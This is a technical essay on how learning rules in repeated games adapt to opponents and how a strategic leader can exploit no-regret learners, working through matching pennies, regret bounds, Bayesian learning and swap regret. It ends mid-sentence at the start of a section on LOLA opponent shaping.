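How fast a learner adapts depends on what it observes and how much of the past it remembers. An example using matching pennies separates the two effects. Odd shows heads for 50 rounds and tails after that, whatever Even does, and Even does not know that a change is coming. A win is now worth 1 and a loss 0, which keeps the attractions in Roth and Erev's rule from going negative.

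### An opponent who switches once

An ordinary fictitious player switches, as before, once the tails outnumber the heads. Here that takes 51 rounds, all of which Even loses.

With a retention rate of 0.9, the 50 heads have a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁴⁹ = 9.95 when Odd switches. After *s* tails, that weight has shrunk to 9.95 × 0.9ˢ, and the tails weigh 10 × (1 − 0.9ˢ). The tails outweigh the heads once 0.9ˢ falls below 10/19.95, or 0.501. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.531 and 0.9⁷ is 0.478, Even switches after 7 losses. Even would still switch after 7 losses if Odd had played 1,000 heads, because the weight of an unbroken run cannot exceed 10.

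Roth and Erev's rule chooses at random, so it has no single moment of switching. A reasonable substitute is the round in which tails becomes as likely as heads. The mean-motion approximation, which replaces each random step by its average, makes this easy to calculate. Let *x* and *y* be the attractions of heads and tails, both starting at 1, with no forgetting. For the first 50 rounds only heads earns anything, so *y* stays at 1 and *x* grows by 1 whenever Even plays heads:

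$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x}{x+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x + \ln x = t + 1.$$

At *t* = 50 this gives *x* = 47.1. From then on *x* stands still and *y* grows:

$$\frac{dy}{ds} = \frac{y}{y+47.1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y + 47.1\ln y = s + 1.$$

The attractions are equal when *y* is also 47.1, which happens at *s* = 47.1 + 47.1 × 3.85 − 1, or about 230 rounds. Much of that time passes before Even has learned anything, because right after the switch it plays tails only one time in 48, and a loss with heads changes neither attraction. Adding up the expected waits between wins with tails gives an average of about 250 rounds, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of around 60.

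Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 cuts the attraction of heads by a tenth after every loss. If both attractions start at 0 and Even plays the higher one except for an occasional random trial, then after 50 wins the attraction of heads is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995 and that of tails is 0. Losses never bring heads all the way to 0, so Even would never switch without trying tails. One successful trial raises tails to 0.1, and heads falls below that after 22 losses. A second would raise tails to 0.19 and reduce the number of losses needed to 16. The lag is therefore about 20 rounds, provided that Even tries tails in that time. It also depends on the starting values, since Even would have switched after 7 losses if both attractions had started at 0.5 and it had not yet tried tails.

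EWA shows what lies between these cases. With $\kappa = 0$, a retention rate $\phi$ and a weight $\delta$ on forgone payoffs, the attraction of heads after a long run is about $\phi^s$ and that of tails about $\delta(1-\phi^s)$. Even switches when

$$\phi^s < \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

At $\phi = 0.9$, this takes 7 rounds for $\delta = 1$ and 11 for $\delta = 0.5$. For $\delta = 0$, no number of rounds is enough, which is the same problem the Q-learner has.

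| Learner | Information used | Memory | Lag in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fictitious play | Opponent's actions | Everything | 51 |
| Fictitious play, retention 0.9 | Opponent's actions | Recent rounds | 7 |
| EWA, retention 0.9, δ = 0.5 | Own payoffs and half of forgone payoffs | Recent rounds | 11 |
| Roth–Erev without forgetting | Own payoffs | Everything | About 230 |
| Q-learning, rate 0.1 | Own payoffs | Recent rounds | About 20, once it has tried tails |

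In this example, memory affects the speed of adaptation at least as much as information does. When their memories are alike, belief-based learners adapt faster than payoff-based ones, taking 51 rounds rather than 230 in one pair and 7 rather than 20 in the other. But the Q-learner, which ignores forgone payoffs, adapts in 20 rounds, less than half the 51 that ordinary fictitious play needs.

Forgetting helps a payoff-based learner only if the learner also experiments. If a Roth–Erev learner has a retention rate of 0.9 and tails earns nothing for 50 rounds, its attraction for tails falls to 0.005, while its attraction for heads is near 10. After the opponent switches to tails, each loss shrinks both attractions by a tenth. Their ratio therefore stays the same, and Even still plays tails only about once in 1,900 rounds. As a result, this learner adapts far more slowly than the one that forgets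 nothing.

A strategic learner can do better than all of them, but only if it correctly forecasts the switch. An Even player who knows that Odd will change in round 51 has no lag. Suppose instead that Even reasons at level 1 and takes Odd for a fictitious player. Whenever Even has shown more heads than tails, it expects Odd to show tails, so it shows tails too. When it has shown more tails, it expects heads and shows heads. Even therefore shows one heads and one tails in every pair of rounds and wins exactly half the rounds. Over 200 rounds it earns 100, while an ordinary fictitious player who starts with heads earns 149. Odd isn't trying to steer Even in this example, but *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) proves that players often have an incentive to steer an opponent who learns.

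### Similar paths at different speeds

The Roth–Erev learner moves in the right direction, but slowly. In *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, Hopkins (2002) showed that this holds much more generally. He compared smoothed fictitious play with reinforcement learning that includes some experimentation, and found that both move, on average, according to a perturbed form of the replicator dynamics. In those dynamics, an action gains probability in proportion to its current probability and to its advantage over the average payoff.

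For Roth and Erev's basic rule, the result takes only a few lines. Let $u(a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current play, $\bar u$ the learner's average payoff, and $S$ the sum of its attractions. Playing $a$ raises its probability $p(a)$ by about $(1-p(a))\,u(a)/S$, and playing some other action $b$ lowers it by about $p(a)\,u(b)/S$. Averaging over the learner's own choices gives

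$$\Delta p(a) \approx \frac{1}{S}\,p(a)\,[u(a)-\bar u].$$

Smoothed fictitious play with sensitivity $\lambda$ moves, after $t$ rounds, by about

$$\Delta p(a) \approx \frac{\lambda}{t}\,p(a)\,[u(a)-\bar u] \;-\; \frac{1}{t}\,p(a)\Big[\ln p(a)-\sum_{a'}p(a')\ln p(a')\Big].$$

The first term is the same apart from the factor in front. The second term comes from the randomness of the logit formula and pulls the probabilities back towards equality. Experimentation has a similar effect on a reinforcement learner.

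The factor $1/S$ sets the reinforcement learner's speed, and $\lambda/t$ sets the smoothed fictitious player's. When Odd switches in the example, $S$ is about 48, so the reinforcement learner's factor is about 0.02. A smoothed fictitious player with $\lambda = 5$ has a factor of 5/50, or 0.1. Hopkins calls speed the main identifiable difference between the two models, with fictitious play being faster. In many games, both end up playing the same way. Any mixed equilibrium that is locally stable under smoothed fictitious play is also locally stable under perturbed reinforcement learning.

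The outcome play settles on is therefore poor evidence of how a player learns. The speed of adaptation is better evidence, but low sensitivity or large starting attractions can slow either kind of learner. The formulas also describe averages, and a single run can differ greatly from them, as the Roth–Erev learner's standard deviation of 60 rounds suggests.

### Guarantees against any opponent

A lag describes one opponent. Regret bounds cover all of them, including one who picks each action to make the learner look bad. For exponential weights with full feedback, let payoffs lie between 0 and *h*, let there be *k* actions, and let the learner increase an action's weight by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ for each *h* of payoff. Hartline shows that over *n* rounds the learner's expected total is at least

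$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{OPT} - \frac{h}{\varepsilon}\ln k,$$

where OPT is what the best single action would have earned. Since OPT is at most *hn*, the learner loses no more than $\varepsilon hn + (h/\varepsilon)\ln k$. A large $\varepsilon$ inflates the first part and a small one the second. They are equal at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$, and dividing by *n* gives the bound on average regret:

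$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le 2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

In matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1, the bound is 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions. For a seller choosing among 1,000 prices, it is only about three times as high as for a player choosing between two sides of a coin.

That changes if the learner sees only its own payoff. The variant of exponential weights described earlier divides each payoff by the probability of the action that earned it. This estimate is right on average but very noisy, since an action played with probability *p* contributes $u/p$ in a few rounds and nothing in the rest. Its average square is $u^2/p$. Weighting these squares by *p* and adding them up gives as much as $kh^2$, where full feedback would give at most $h^2$. The bound becomes a multiple of

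$$h\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{n}},$$

and the learner needs on the order of *k* times as many rounds for the same guarantee. With 100 possible prices, that is the difference between a hundred days and 27 years of daily pricing.

Neither bound guarantees a short lag. In the first 100 rounds against the switching opponent, always playing heads earns 50, and so does always playing tails. An ordinary fictitious player who starts with heads also earns 50, so it has no regret, even though it lost the last 50 rounds. Regret is measured against the best single action, and no single action does well against an opponent who changes halfway.

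### Fast adaptation and noise

Hartline's trade-off between speed and noise applies to exponential weights when the learner starts with equal weights. After a long run of heads, though, the learning rate doesn't affect when the learner switches to favoring tails. The weights are equal again when heads and tails have earned the same total, which takes 50 rounds at any value of $\varepsilon$. To recover faster, a learner has to discount or discard old payoffs.

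The cost of forgetting appears when the opponent has not changed at all. Suppose Odd shows heads 60% of the time, independently in each round, so that Even should always play heads. A learner with a short memory will now and then see a cluster of tails and switch for no good reason. The variance of its belief is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times (1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$, and a normal approximation then gives the share of rounds in which the belief falls below one half:

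| Fictitious play with | Lag after a long run of heads | Rounds on the wrong side against 60% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest round (Cournot) | 1 | 40% |
| Retention 0.9 | 7 | About 19% |
| Retention 0.98 | 35 | About 2% |

The better retention rate depends on how often the opponent changes. If Odd alternates between long spells of 60% heads and 60% tails, a learner with a retention rate of 0.9 loses more to false alarms than one with a rate of 0.98, but less at each reversal. By a rough calculation, the 0.9 learner does better overall if reversals come more often than about once every 200 rounds.

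A learner can also adjust its memory during play, as self-tuning EWA does. Against the switching opponent, it keeps all its experience while heads continues, discards over 90% of it after the second tails, and switches its own choice after only a few losses. The drawback is that it also forgets when the opponent hasn't changed. Against an Odd player who shows 60% heads throughout, chance runs count as surprises, and the rule forgets on average about as fast as one with a fixed retention rate of 0.87.

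### Bayesian learners

So far the opponent has followed a fixed strategy. When both players learn, each one's adjustments change the other's best reply, so play may not settle.

The most encouraging result assumes players far more capable than those who follow the rules above. Each player starts with a prior belief over the opponent's possible strategies for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes's rule, and always plays a best reply to their current belief. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if these beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, the players eventually predict the future course of play accurately, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players need to know only their own payoffs.

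Compatibility means, roughly, that a player never gives zero probability to something that can really happen. The switching opponent shows why this matters. Suppose Even starts out considering three possibilities equally likely: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin in every round. After ten heads, Even is 99.9% sure of "always heads". The first tails, in round 51, rules that out, and "always tails" has already been ruled out, so only the fair coin is left. Even then believes in the fair coin for ever, however many tails follow. If Even had also given some small probability to "heads for *m* rounds, then tails for good" for every *m*, the first tails would have convinced Even that the opponent had changed to tails for good, and Even would have switched after a single loss.

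Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave another proof of convergence and thought it cast doubt on the result's relevance. The result requires players to agree in advance on what is possible, and that agreement already brings them partway to equilibrium.

Players cannot meet the condition by giving some probability to every strategy. In the 1996 version of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar points out that for any forecasting rule there is an opponent who shows tails whenever the rule gives heads a probability above one half, and heads otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least one half in every round. So every player can learn to predict only some strategies, and the opponent's best reply may not be among them.

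In Nachbar's own example, both players consider only the three possibilities above, but neither player's best reply is among them. Even thinks that Odd might always show the same side, so Even's best reply is to watch Odd's first coin and match it from then on. Likewise, Odd's best reply is to watch Even's first coin and show the opposite from then on. If both begin with heads, Even keeps showing heads and Odd switches to tails. By round 3, Even has seen both sides and concludes that Odd is tossing a fair coin. Even never finds a reason to change, and loses every round from the second onwards.

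Nachbar (1997) shows that this problem also arises with longer lists of strategies. He assumes that the strategies a player can learn to predict form a "neutral" set, one that does not favour particular players, actions or payoffs. An example is the set of all strategies up to some level of complexity. In many repeated games, each player who optimises then chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play. In matching pennies, this holds however patient the players are. Making the set larger does not help, because the best reply becomes more complicated too. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a larger class of games. He claims only that caution and rationality do not ensure successful learning, not that learning must fail.

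*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) gives a partial positive result by requiring only that players be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set. This is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. According to *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), which applies this theory to language-model agents, the obstacle remains in games where every player would get less by openly committing to one action than the lowest payoff the opponent could hold them to in a single round. Matching pennies is one of these games, because a player who announces their choice earns 0, while a player who tosses the coin in secret earns one half on average.

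### Cycles whose averages settle

Simple learners can come close to equilibrium in a weaker sense. Suppose Even and Odd both use ordinary fictitious play, start with heads, and repeat their last choice when their attractions tie. Even then shows 3 heads, 10 tails, 18 heads, 26 tails and 34 heads. Each run is longer than the last because a longer history takes longer to outweigh. The sixteenth run lasts 122 rounds and ends in round 993, by which time Even has shown heads 47% of the time. The frequencies and the players' beliefs both approach one half, but neither player ever randomizes, and the runs are so long that an observer could predict nearly every move.

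The averages converge here because the game is a contest over a fixed prize. Suppose that each player's regret is at most *r*, that Even earns *w* per round, and that Even and Odd show heads with frequencies *p* and *q*. Even's best single action would have earned ½ + |*q* − ½|, which can be at most *w* + *r*. Odd's would have earned ½ + |*p* − ½|, at most 1 − *w* + *r*. Adding the two gives

$$|p-\tfrac12| + |q-\tfrac12| \le 2r.$$

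The action frequencies of any two learners whose regret vanishes must therefore approach one half, however much they cycle along the way. Under smoothed fictitious play, the choice probabilities themselves can also converge. According to *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Fudenberg and Kreps proved this in 1993 for games whose only equilibrium is mixed, and later authors extended the result to other games with two actions per player.

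With three actions, even the averages may fail to converge. *Modelling How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2008) compares two versions of rock–paper–scissors. If a win scores 2 or 3 and a loss scores −1, most learning rules lead to the mixed equilibrium. If a win scores only 1 and a loss scores −2 or −3, fictitious play moves away from the equilibrium towards a cycle called the Shapley triangle. Each circuit takes longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so the latest stretch of play always dominates the average.

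Forgetting stops this slowdown. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins found that if the players discount old rounds at a constant rate, they still cycle close to the triangle, but at a steady pace, and the average converges, though not necessarily to the equilibrium. Hopkins adds a fourth action called "Dumb", which players use half the time in the only Nash equilibrium. In one version of the game, learners cycle among rock, paper and scissors, and the theory predicts that they stop using Dumb. In another, with different payoffs but the same equilibrium, they learn to play Dumb half the time.

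Such cycles also occur outside specially constructed games. Pangallo and colleagues calculated how often best replies form a closed loop when payoffs are random. With ten actions per player and strongly opposed interests (a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs), only 2.7% of games have no loops. Real markets are not random games, but there is little reason to assume in advance that learning will lead to equilibrium in a complicated, competitive market.

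## Theory: how much an opponent can take from a learner

A slow learner loses payoff even to an opponent who ignores it. An opponent who knows the learning rule can take more, by predicting how the learner will respond to each possible sequence of actions and choosing the most profitable sequence. Hartline calls this opponent the leader.

### Learners that never randomise

Deterministic learners are the easiest to exploit. Suppose Even uses ordinary fictitious play in matching pennies, starts with heads, and repeats its last choice when the tally of Odd's coins is tied. Odd can then win every round with a simple pattern:

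| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even's coin | H | T | T | H | H | T | T | H |
| Odd's coin | T | H | H | T | T | H | H | T |
| Odd's heads and tails so far | 0–1 | 1–1 | 2–1 | 2–2 | 2–3 | 3–3 | 4–3 | 4–4 |

After 100 rounds, Even has lost 100 pennies. Odd has shown each side 50 times, so Even would have lost nothing overall by always showing the same side. Even's regret is therefore one penny per round. Someone who looked only at how often Odd showed each side would think Odd was tossing a fair coin.

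Odd can exploit any deterministic rule by running it in advance to predict its moves. Adding forgetting or level-2 reasoning to the rule changes the pattern of play Odd needs, but Odd can still exploit it.

### Small gains in zero-sum games

A learner that randomises and has vanishing regret cannot lose matching pennies at a steady rate. Over a long game, it earns almost as much per round as the best fixed reply to how often its opponent plays heads and tails. That reply earns at least zero whatever the frequencies are, so the opponent's average winnings shrink towards zero. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves the corresponding result for every constant-sum game.

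Odd can still win a little. Suppose Even uses exponential weights with learning rate $\lambda$, and Odd simply alternates heads and tails. Before each heads, Odd has shown both sides equally often, so Even picks either side with equal probability and Odd wins nothing on average. Before each tails, Odd has shown one more heads than tails. Even's weights are then in the ratio $e^{\lambda}$ to $e^{-\lambda}$, so Even leans towards heads, and Odd wins on average

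$$\frac{e^{\lambda}-e^{-\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{-\lambda}} \approx \lambda.$$

Odd therefore wins about $\lambda/2$ per round. If Even chooses the learning rate based on the length of the game, as in the regret bound for exponential weights, Odd wins about 2 pennies over 100 rounds and about 21 over 10,000.

In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) find such gains against a family of randomising rules that includes exponential weights. Alternating play can earn the leader an amount proportional to $\lambda T$ over $T$ rounds, because the learner keeps adjusting to what the leader has just done. The leader can also play its equilibrium strategy throughout and profit while the learner is still trying inferior actions. This earns an amount proportional to $1/\lambda$, but nothing in matching pennies, where heads and tails do equally well against a fair coin. Lowering $\lambda$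 reduces the first amount but raises the second, so the learner cannot make both small. Even the best choice of $\lambda$ leaves the leader a total gain that grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

Noise does not necessarily protect the learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) studies a learner that acts on inaccurate payoff totals and lowers its learning rate as the game goes on. The leader knows the learner's rule but never sees the errors. If the learner stays responsive enough and its learning rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the leader's total gain from alternating play over $T$ rounds still grows with $\sqrt{T}$, but the gain per round is tiny in a long game.

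### The Stackelberg value

In games that are not zero-sum, the leader can gain without the learner losing the same amount, so low regret does not limit the leader's payoff in this way. The benchmark for these games, the Stackelberg value, is in symbols

$$V = \max_{q}\;\max_{a\in BR(q)}\;\sum_b q(b)\,v(a,b).$$

Here $q$ is the leader's mixed strategy, $v(a,b)$ is the leader's payoff when the learner plays $a$ and the leader plays $b$, and $BR(q)$ is the set of the learner's best replies to $q$. The definition assumes that the learner breaks ties between best replies in the leader's favor.

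The leader can earn close to $V$ per round against any learner with vanishing regret by playing the same mixed strategy in every round. The learner eventually finds the best reply and rarely departs from it. If several replies tie for best, Deng and colleagues have the leader change its strategy slightly to make the reply it wants strictly best. This works if the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative always matches or beats.

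### The manipulation game

Deng and colleagues show that a leader can do much better than $V$ against many common learning rules. These rules are mean-based, meaning they nearly always play an action that has done well over the whole history. Formally, let $\gamma$ tend to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. A learner is mean-based if, whenever one action's total past payoff is more than $\gamma T$ below another's, it plays the worse action with probability at most $\gamma$. Exponential weights is mean-based at the usual learning rates, and so are common versions of it that use only the learner's own payoffs. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang also count ordinary fictitious play as mean-based in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025).

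The example has a leader with two actions and a learner with three. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader: Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Down would rather play Mid. Suppose the leader commits to playing Up with probability $p$:

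| Probability of Up | Learner's best reply | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Mid | −2 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.909 | Right | 2 − 4*p*, which is below 0 |
| Above 0.909 | Left | 0 |

At exactly 0.5, Right is still a best reply and the leader earns 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Now let the leader play Up for 100 rounds and then Down for 100 rounds, against a fictitious player who starts with Left and moves to Right when those two tie. The learner's choices depend on the total each action would have earned so far:

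| After | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds of Up | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left |
| 10 rounds of Down | 0 | −90 | 0 | Right |
| 50 rounds of Down | −40 | −50 | 0 | Right |
| 99 rounds of Down | −89 | −1 | 0 | Right |

The leader earns nothing in the first 110 rounds and 2 in each of the last 90, for a total of 180. The rounds of Up leave Mid with a total of −100. Mid is the best reply throughout the second half, but it needs 100 rounds of Down to make up the deficit, and by then the game is over.

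The same plan works against exponential weights. At a learning rate of 0.5, the leader earns about 145 on average, mainly because the learner takes longer to settle on Left at the start. The leader can fix the whole sequence in advance, without observing the learner.

The fictitious player has no regret at the end. It earned 10 while the leader played Up, lost 10 over the next ten rounds, and earned nothing after that, for a total of 0. Always playing Left would have lost 90, and always playing Mid or Right would have earned 0, so no single action would have earned more.

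Deng and colleagues show that a manipulation like this works only if the learner has at least three actions. With two, there are three ways to swap actions: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps. If the learner has vanishing regret, neither of those swaps would have helped much, so exchanging the actions would not have either, and the learner also has vanishing swap regret.

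### Why low swap regret prevents the manipulation

Swap regret judges each action only on the rounds in which the learner played it:

$$R^{\text{swap}}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_a \max_{a'}\sum_{t:\,a_t=a}\big[u(a',b_t)-u(a,b_t)\big].$$

The fictitious player chose Left in 110 rounds, and no other action would have earned more in those rounds. It chose Right in the other 90, when the leader always played Down. Right earned 0 in those 90 rounds, and Mid would have earned 90. The fictitious player's swap regret is therefore 90/200, or 0.45 per round, although its ordinary regret is zero.

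A learner can keep swap regret low by keeping a separate record for each action. Suppose the leader tries its plan against a simplified version of this learner. During the first 110 rounds, the learner plays Left and builds up the same totals as before, but only in the record for Left. Right is now the best action in that record, so the learner switches to Right. The record for Right is still empty, and after one round of Down it shows −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so the learner moves to Mid. If the leader keeps playing Down, the learner stays there, because Mid also has the highest total in the record for Mid. The leader therefore earns 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the last 89 rounds.

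Actual algorithms with vanishing swap regret randomise and adjust more gradually. In a construction by Blum and Mansour that Hartline describes, the learner runs a separate copy of an ordinary algorithm, such as exponential weights, for each action. In each round it picks one copy at random and plays the action that copy recommends. It sets the probabilities so that it is as likely to pick an action's copy as to play that action. The more likely it is to play Right in a round, for example, the more that round counts in the copy for Right. Each copy has low ordinary regret on its weighted rounds, and the sum of these regrets bounds the learner's swap regret.

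Low swap regret limits the leader's payoff in every such two-player game, not just this one. To see why, group the rounds by the learner's action. Let $f_a$ be the share of rounds in which the learner played $a$, and let $r_a$ be its average loss in those rounds compared with the best alternative. If $r_a$ is zero, $a$ was a best reply to the leader's frequencies in those rounds. The leader could have committed to those frequencies from the start, so it earned at most $V$ there. If $r_a$ is positive, the leader may have earned more, but by no more than $C r_a$, where the constant $C$ depends only on the game. Averaging over the groups gives

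$$\text{leader's average payoff} \;\le\; \sum_a f_a\,(V + C r_a) \;=\; V + C\,R^{\text{swap}}_T.$$

As swap regret goes to zero, the limit approaches $V$. In the manipulation game, $C$ is 2 and swap regret was 0.45, so the leader could earn at most 0.9 per round, which is exactly what it earned.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee can take a long time to have any effect. Hartline gives a bound on swap regret of $2h\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$ for a learner with $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs that span a range of $h$. For the learner in the manipulation game, this bound is 0.51 after 200 rounds. The fictitious player's swap regret is 0.45, so the bound does not rule out the full manipulation in a game of that length. It takes about 21,000 rounds to guarantee that the leader gains no more than 0.1 per round.

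It can take even longer when a mistake hurts the learner little but helps the leader a lot. In another of Hartline's games, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, the learner earns 0.01 if it plays Right against Up, and all other payoffs are 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But $C$ is 100, so a learner with swap regret of only 0.005 may let the leader earn 0.5 per round.

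Low swap regret is not enough to protect a learner in games where players have private information or move in sequence, according to work that Hartline reviews. For example, a seller may set prices for a buyer whose valuation changes from round to round. If the buyer uses a mean-based rule, the seller can extract the buyer's entire surplus, which is more than the seller could earn from the best fixed price. Protecting the buyer requires a more demanding version of swap regret.

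Having several learners causes another problem. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace whose owner faces many sellers, each using its own algorithm. Even if every seller has vanishing swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time. Although the sellers randomise independently in each round, their responses to the owner's changes can make their actions correlated over the whole game.

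Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent such joint manipulation if all the sellers use them. The algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in every round, which is impractical in large games. The researchers also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithms can offer the same protection in general.

### Finding the best manipulation

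A mean-based learner's payoff totals determine what it will do next, and each action by the leader changes those totals. The leader can therefore steer the learner, but Deng and colleagues left open how to calculate the best sequence of actions.

Later work showed that no efficient method exists for games in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved this for exponential weights. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to leaders who can randomise in every round. It showed that it is hard even to get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible payoff. The proof constructs games in which anyone who found a near-optimal manipulation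 could tell whether a network contains a large set of points with no two connected, which is known to be hard.

This result gives learners only limited protection. The hard games have very many actions, and the result concerns leaders who want nearly the maximum. A leader who wants only a decent profit may easily find a plan, such as switching once halfway through the manipulation game. In zero-sum games, even a near-optimal plan is easy to find. If the leader plays a best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round, its total payoff is within the learner's regret bound of the maximum.

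### What the leader needs to know

The leader's plan in the manipulation game does not depend on which mean-based rule the learner uses. But the leader needs to know the learner's payoffs to predict that 100 rounds of Up will make Mid unattractive to the learner for the next 100.

Without that knowledge, the leader has to find out how the learner responds to different strategies, which is slow if the learner has a long memory. Suppose the leader has played Up in 90% of 1,000 rounds and wants to know how a fictitious player would respond to a 50% mix. It must first play Down for the next 800 rounds to bring Up's share to 50%. Earlier work cited by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues shows that the rounds needed to approximate the Stackelberg value this way can grow exponentially with the number of actions the learner has.

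Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest a more modest goal for the leader, which is to find a strategy that no small change would improve much, even if it may earn less than the Stackelberg value. The leader searches for one by making small changes to its average behaviour and watching for changes in the learner's response. Under some conditions on the game, the number of rounds this takes grows polynomially with the size of the game but exponentially with the precision the leader wants.

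A copy of the learning algorithm would make the task much easier. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a leader with a simulator that predicts the learner's next move from the history of play. If the simulator is accurate enough, the leader can find a nearly optimal Stackelberg strategy in a polynomial number of interactions in a large class of games. A seller that buys a widely available pricing algorithm may therefore be easier to exploit than one that writes its own, because rivals can buy the same program and experiment on it.

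Handina and colleagues show that a leader with an unreliable forecast of the learner's payoffs cannot, in general, both earn close to the Stackelberg value if the forecast is right and keep its own regret low if the forecast is wrong.

A long memory therefore makes a learner safer against a leader who is still finding out what the learner wants, because it slows that leader down, but it helps a leader who already knows.

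### Why a player would rather teach

Many uncoupled learning rules can lead players to equilibrium if everyone uses them. Schipper asks whether a player would want to use such a rule when the opponent does, and shows that often they would not. His example is a market with two firms, run by Rowena and Colin. Rowena can produce a medium or a large quantity, and Colin a small or a medium one. Rowena's payoff comes first:

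| | Colin: small | Colin: medium |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena: medium | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena: large | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Medium is always better for Rowena, and Colin's best reply to it is also medium. In equilibrium, both earn 13.

A second market is identical except that Rowena earns 17 and 14 from the large quantity instead of 15 and 9. Large is now better for her whatever Colin does. Colin's best reply to large is small, so in equilibrium she chooses large and he chooses small. Colin's payoffs are the same in both markets, so if his learning rule ignores Rowena's payoffs, he can tell the markets apart only by what she does.

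Rowena can exploit this in the first market by behaving exactly as she would in the second. A rule that leads Colin to equilibrium in every game must then lead him to produce the small quantity. Rowena earns 15 instead of 13, and Colin earns 7 instead of 13. She could earn almost 15.5 by producing the large quantity slightly more than half the time and the small quantity otherwise, because Colin would still prefer to produce the small quantity.

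Schipper proves a general version for two-player games that have an equilibrium without randomisation. Averaged over all such games, a player who teaches earns at least the average payoff from the best commitment to a single action, and strictly more than a player who adopts the learning rule. Exceptions include games in which each player's best action does not depend on the other's choice, and games in which one outcome is best for both.

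One objection is that people who need to learn to play a game probably cannot choose the best way of learning it. Schipper takes this seriously, but points out that some participants in laboratory experiments do teach their opponents.

### Sophistication is a poor guide to safety

A learner that uses more information or reasons further ahead is not necessarily harder to exploit. Fictitious play uses the opponent's actions to calculate what its own other actions would have earned, yet it lost every round of matching pennies and gave up 180 in the manipulation game. Hartline notes that a learner can achieve vanishing swap regret using only its own payoffs. Against such a learner, which doesn't forecast its opponent's actions, the leader can average no more than the Stackelberg value in either game in the long run.

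However, seeing only its own payoffs does not by itself protect a learner, because mean-based rules that use only those payoffs are vulnerable to the same manipulation. A payoff-based learner also needs more rounds to reduce its swap regret to a given level, so it remains exploitable for longer.

Forgetting can help a learner in some games but not in others. A fictitious player with a retention rate of 0.9 moves to Right after one round of Down and to Mid after seven. The leader earns only 12 before the learner reaches Mid. To exploit the learner again, the leader would have to play Up for 17 rounds, losing 2 in each. But in matching pennies, the same learner loses every round to an Odd player who knows its rule, because it never randomises.

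In these examples, how safe the learner is depends mostly on whether it randomises and whether it can keep playing an action that has stopped working because of old evidence. A swap-regret guarantee covers both, which is one reason researchers have proposed it as a standard for auditing pricing algorithms. But it only stops the leader from earning more than the Stackelberg value, which can still leave the learner with a low payoff. If Rowena always produces the large quantity, Colin ends up earning 7 even with no swap regret.

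## Simulations: learning algorithms playing each other

Theorems about learning mostly describe the long run or the worst possible opponent. A simulation runs particular learners against each other for a fixed number of rounds, so it can show how quickly they adapt and what payoff each one gets along the way. It also works for learners such as neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can derive from the update rule alone. But each result holds only for the games, opponents and parameter values the researchers tried.

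### The extra term in LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA. They compared it with a naive learner, which keeps changing its strategy in the direction that most increases its own expected payoff and assumes that the opponent's strategy will stay the same. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that describe the two players' strategies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected discounted payoffs. With a step size of $\alpha$, a naive player 1 updates its strategy by

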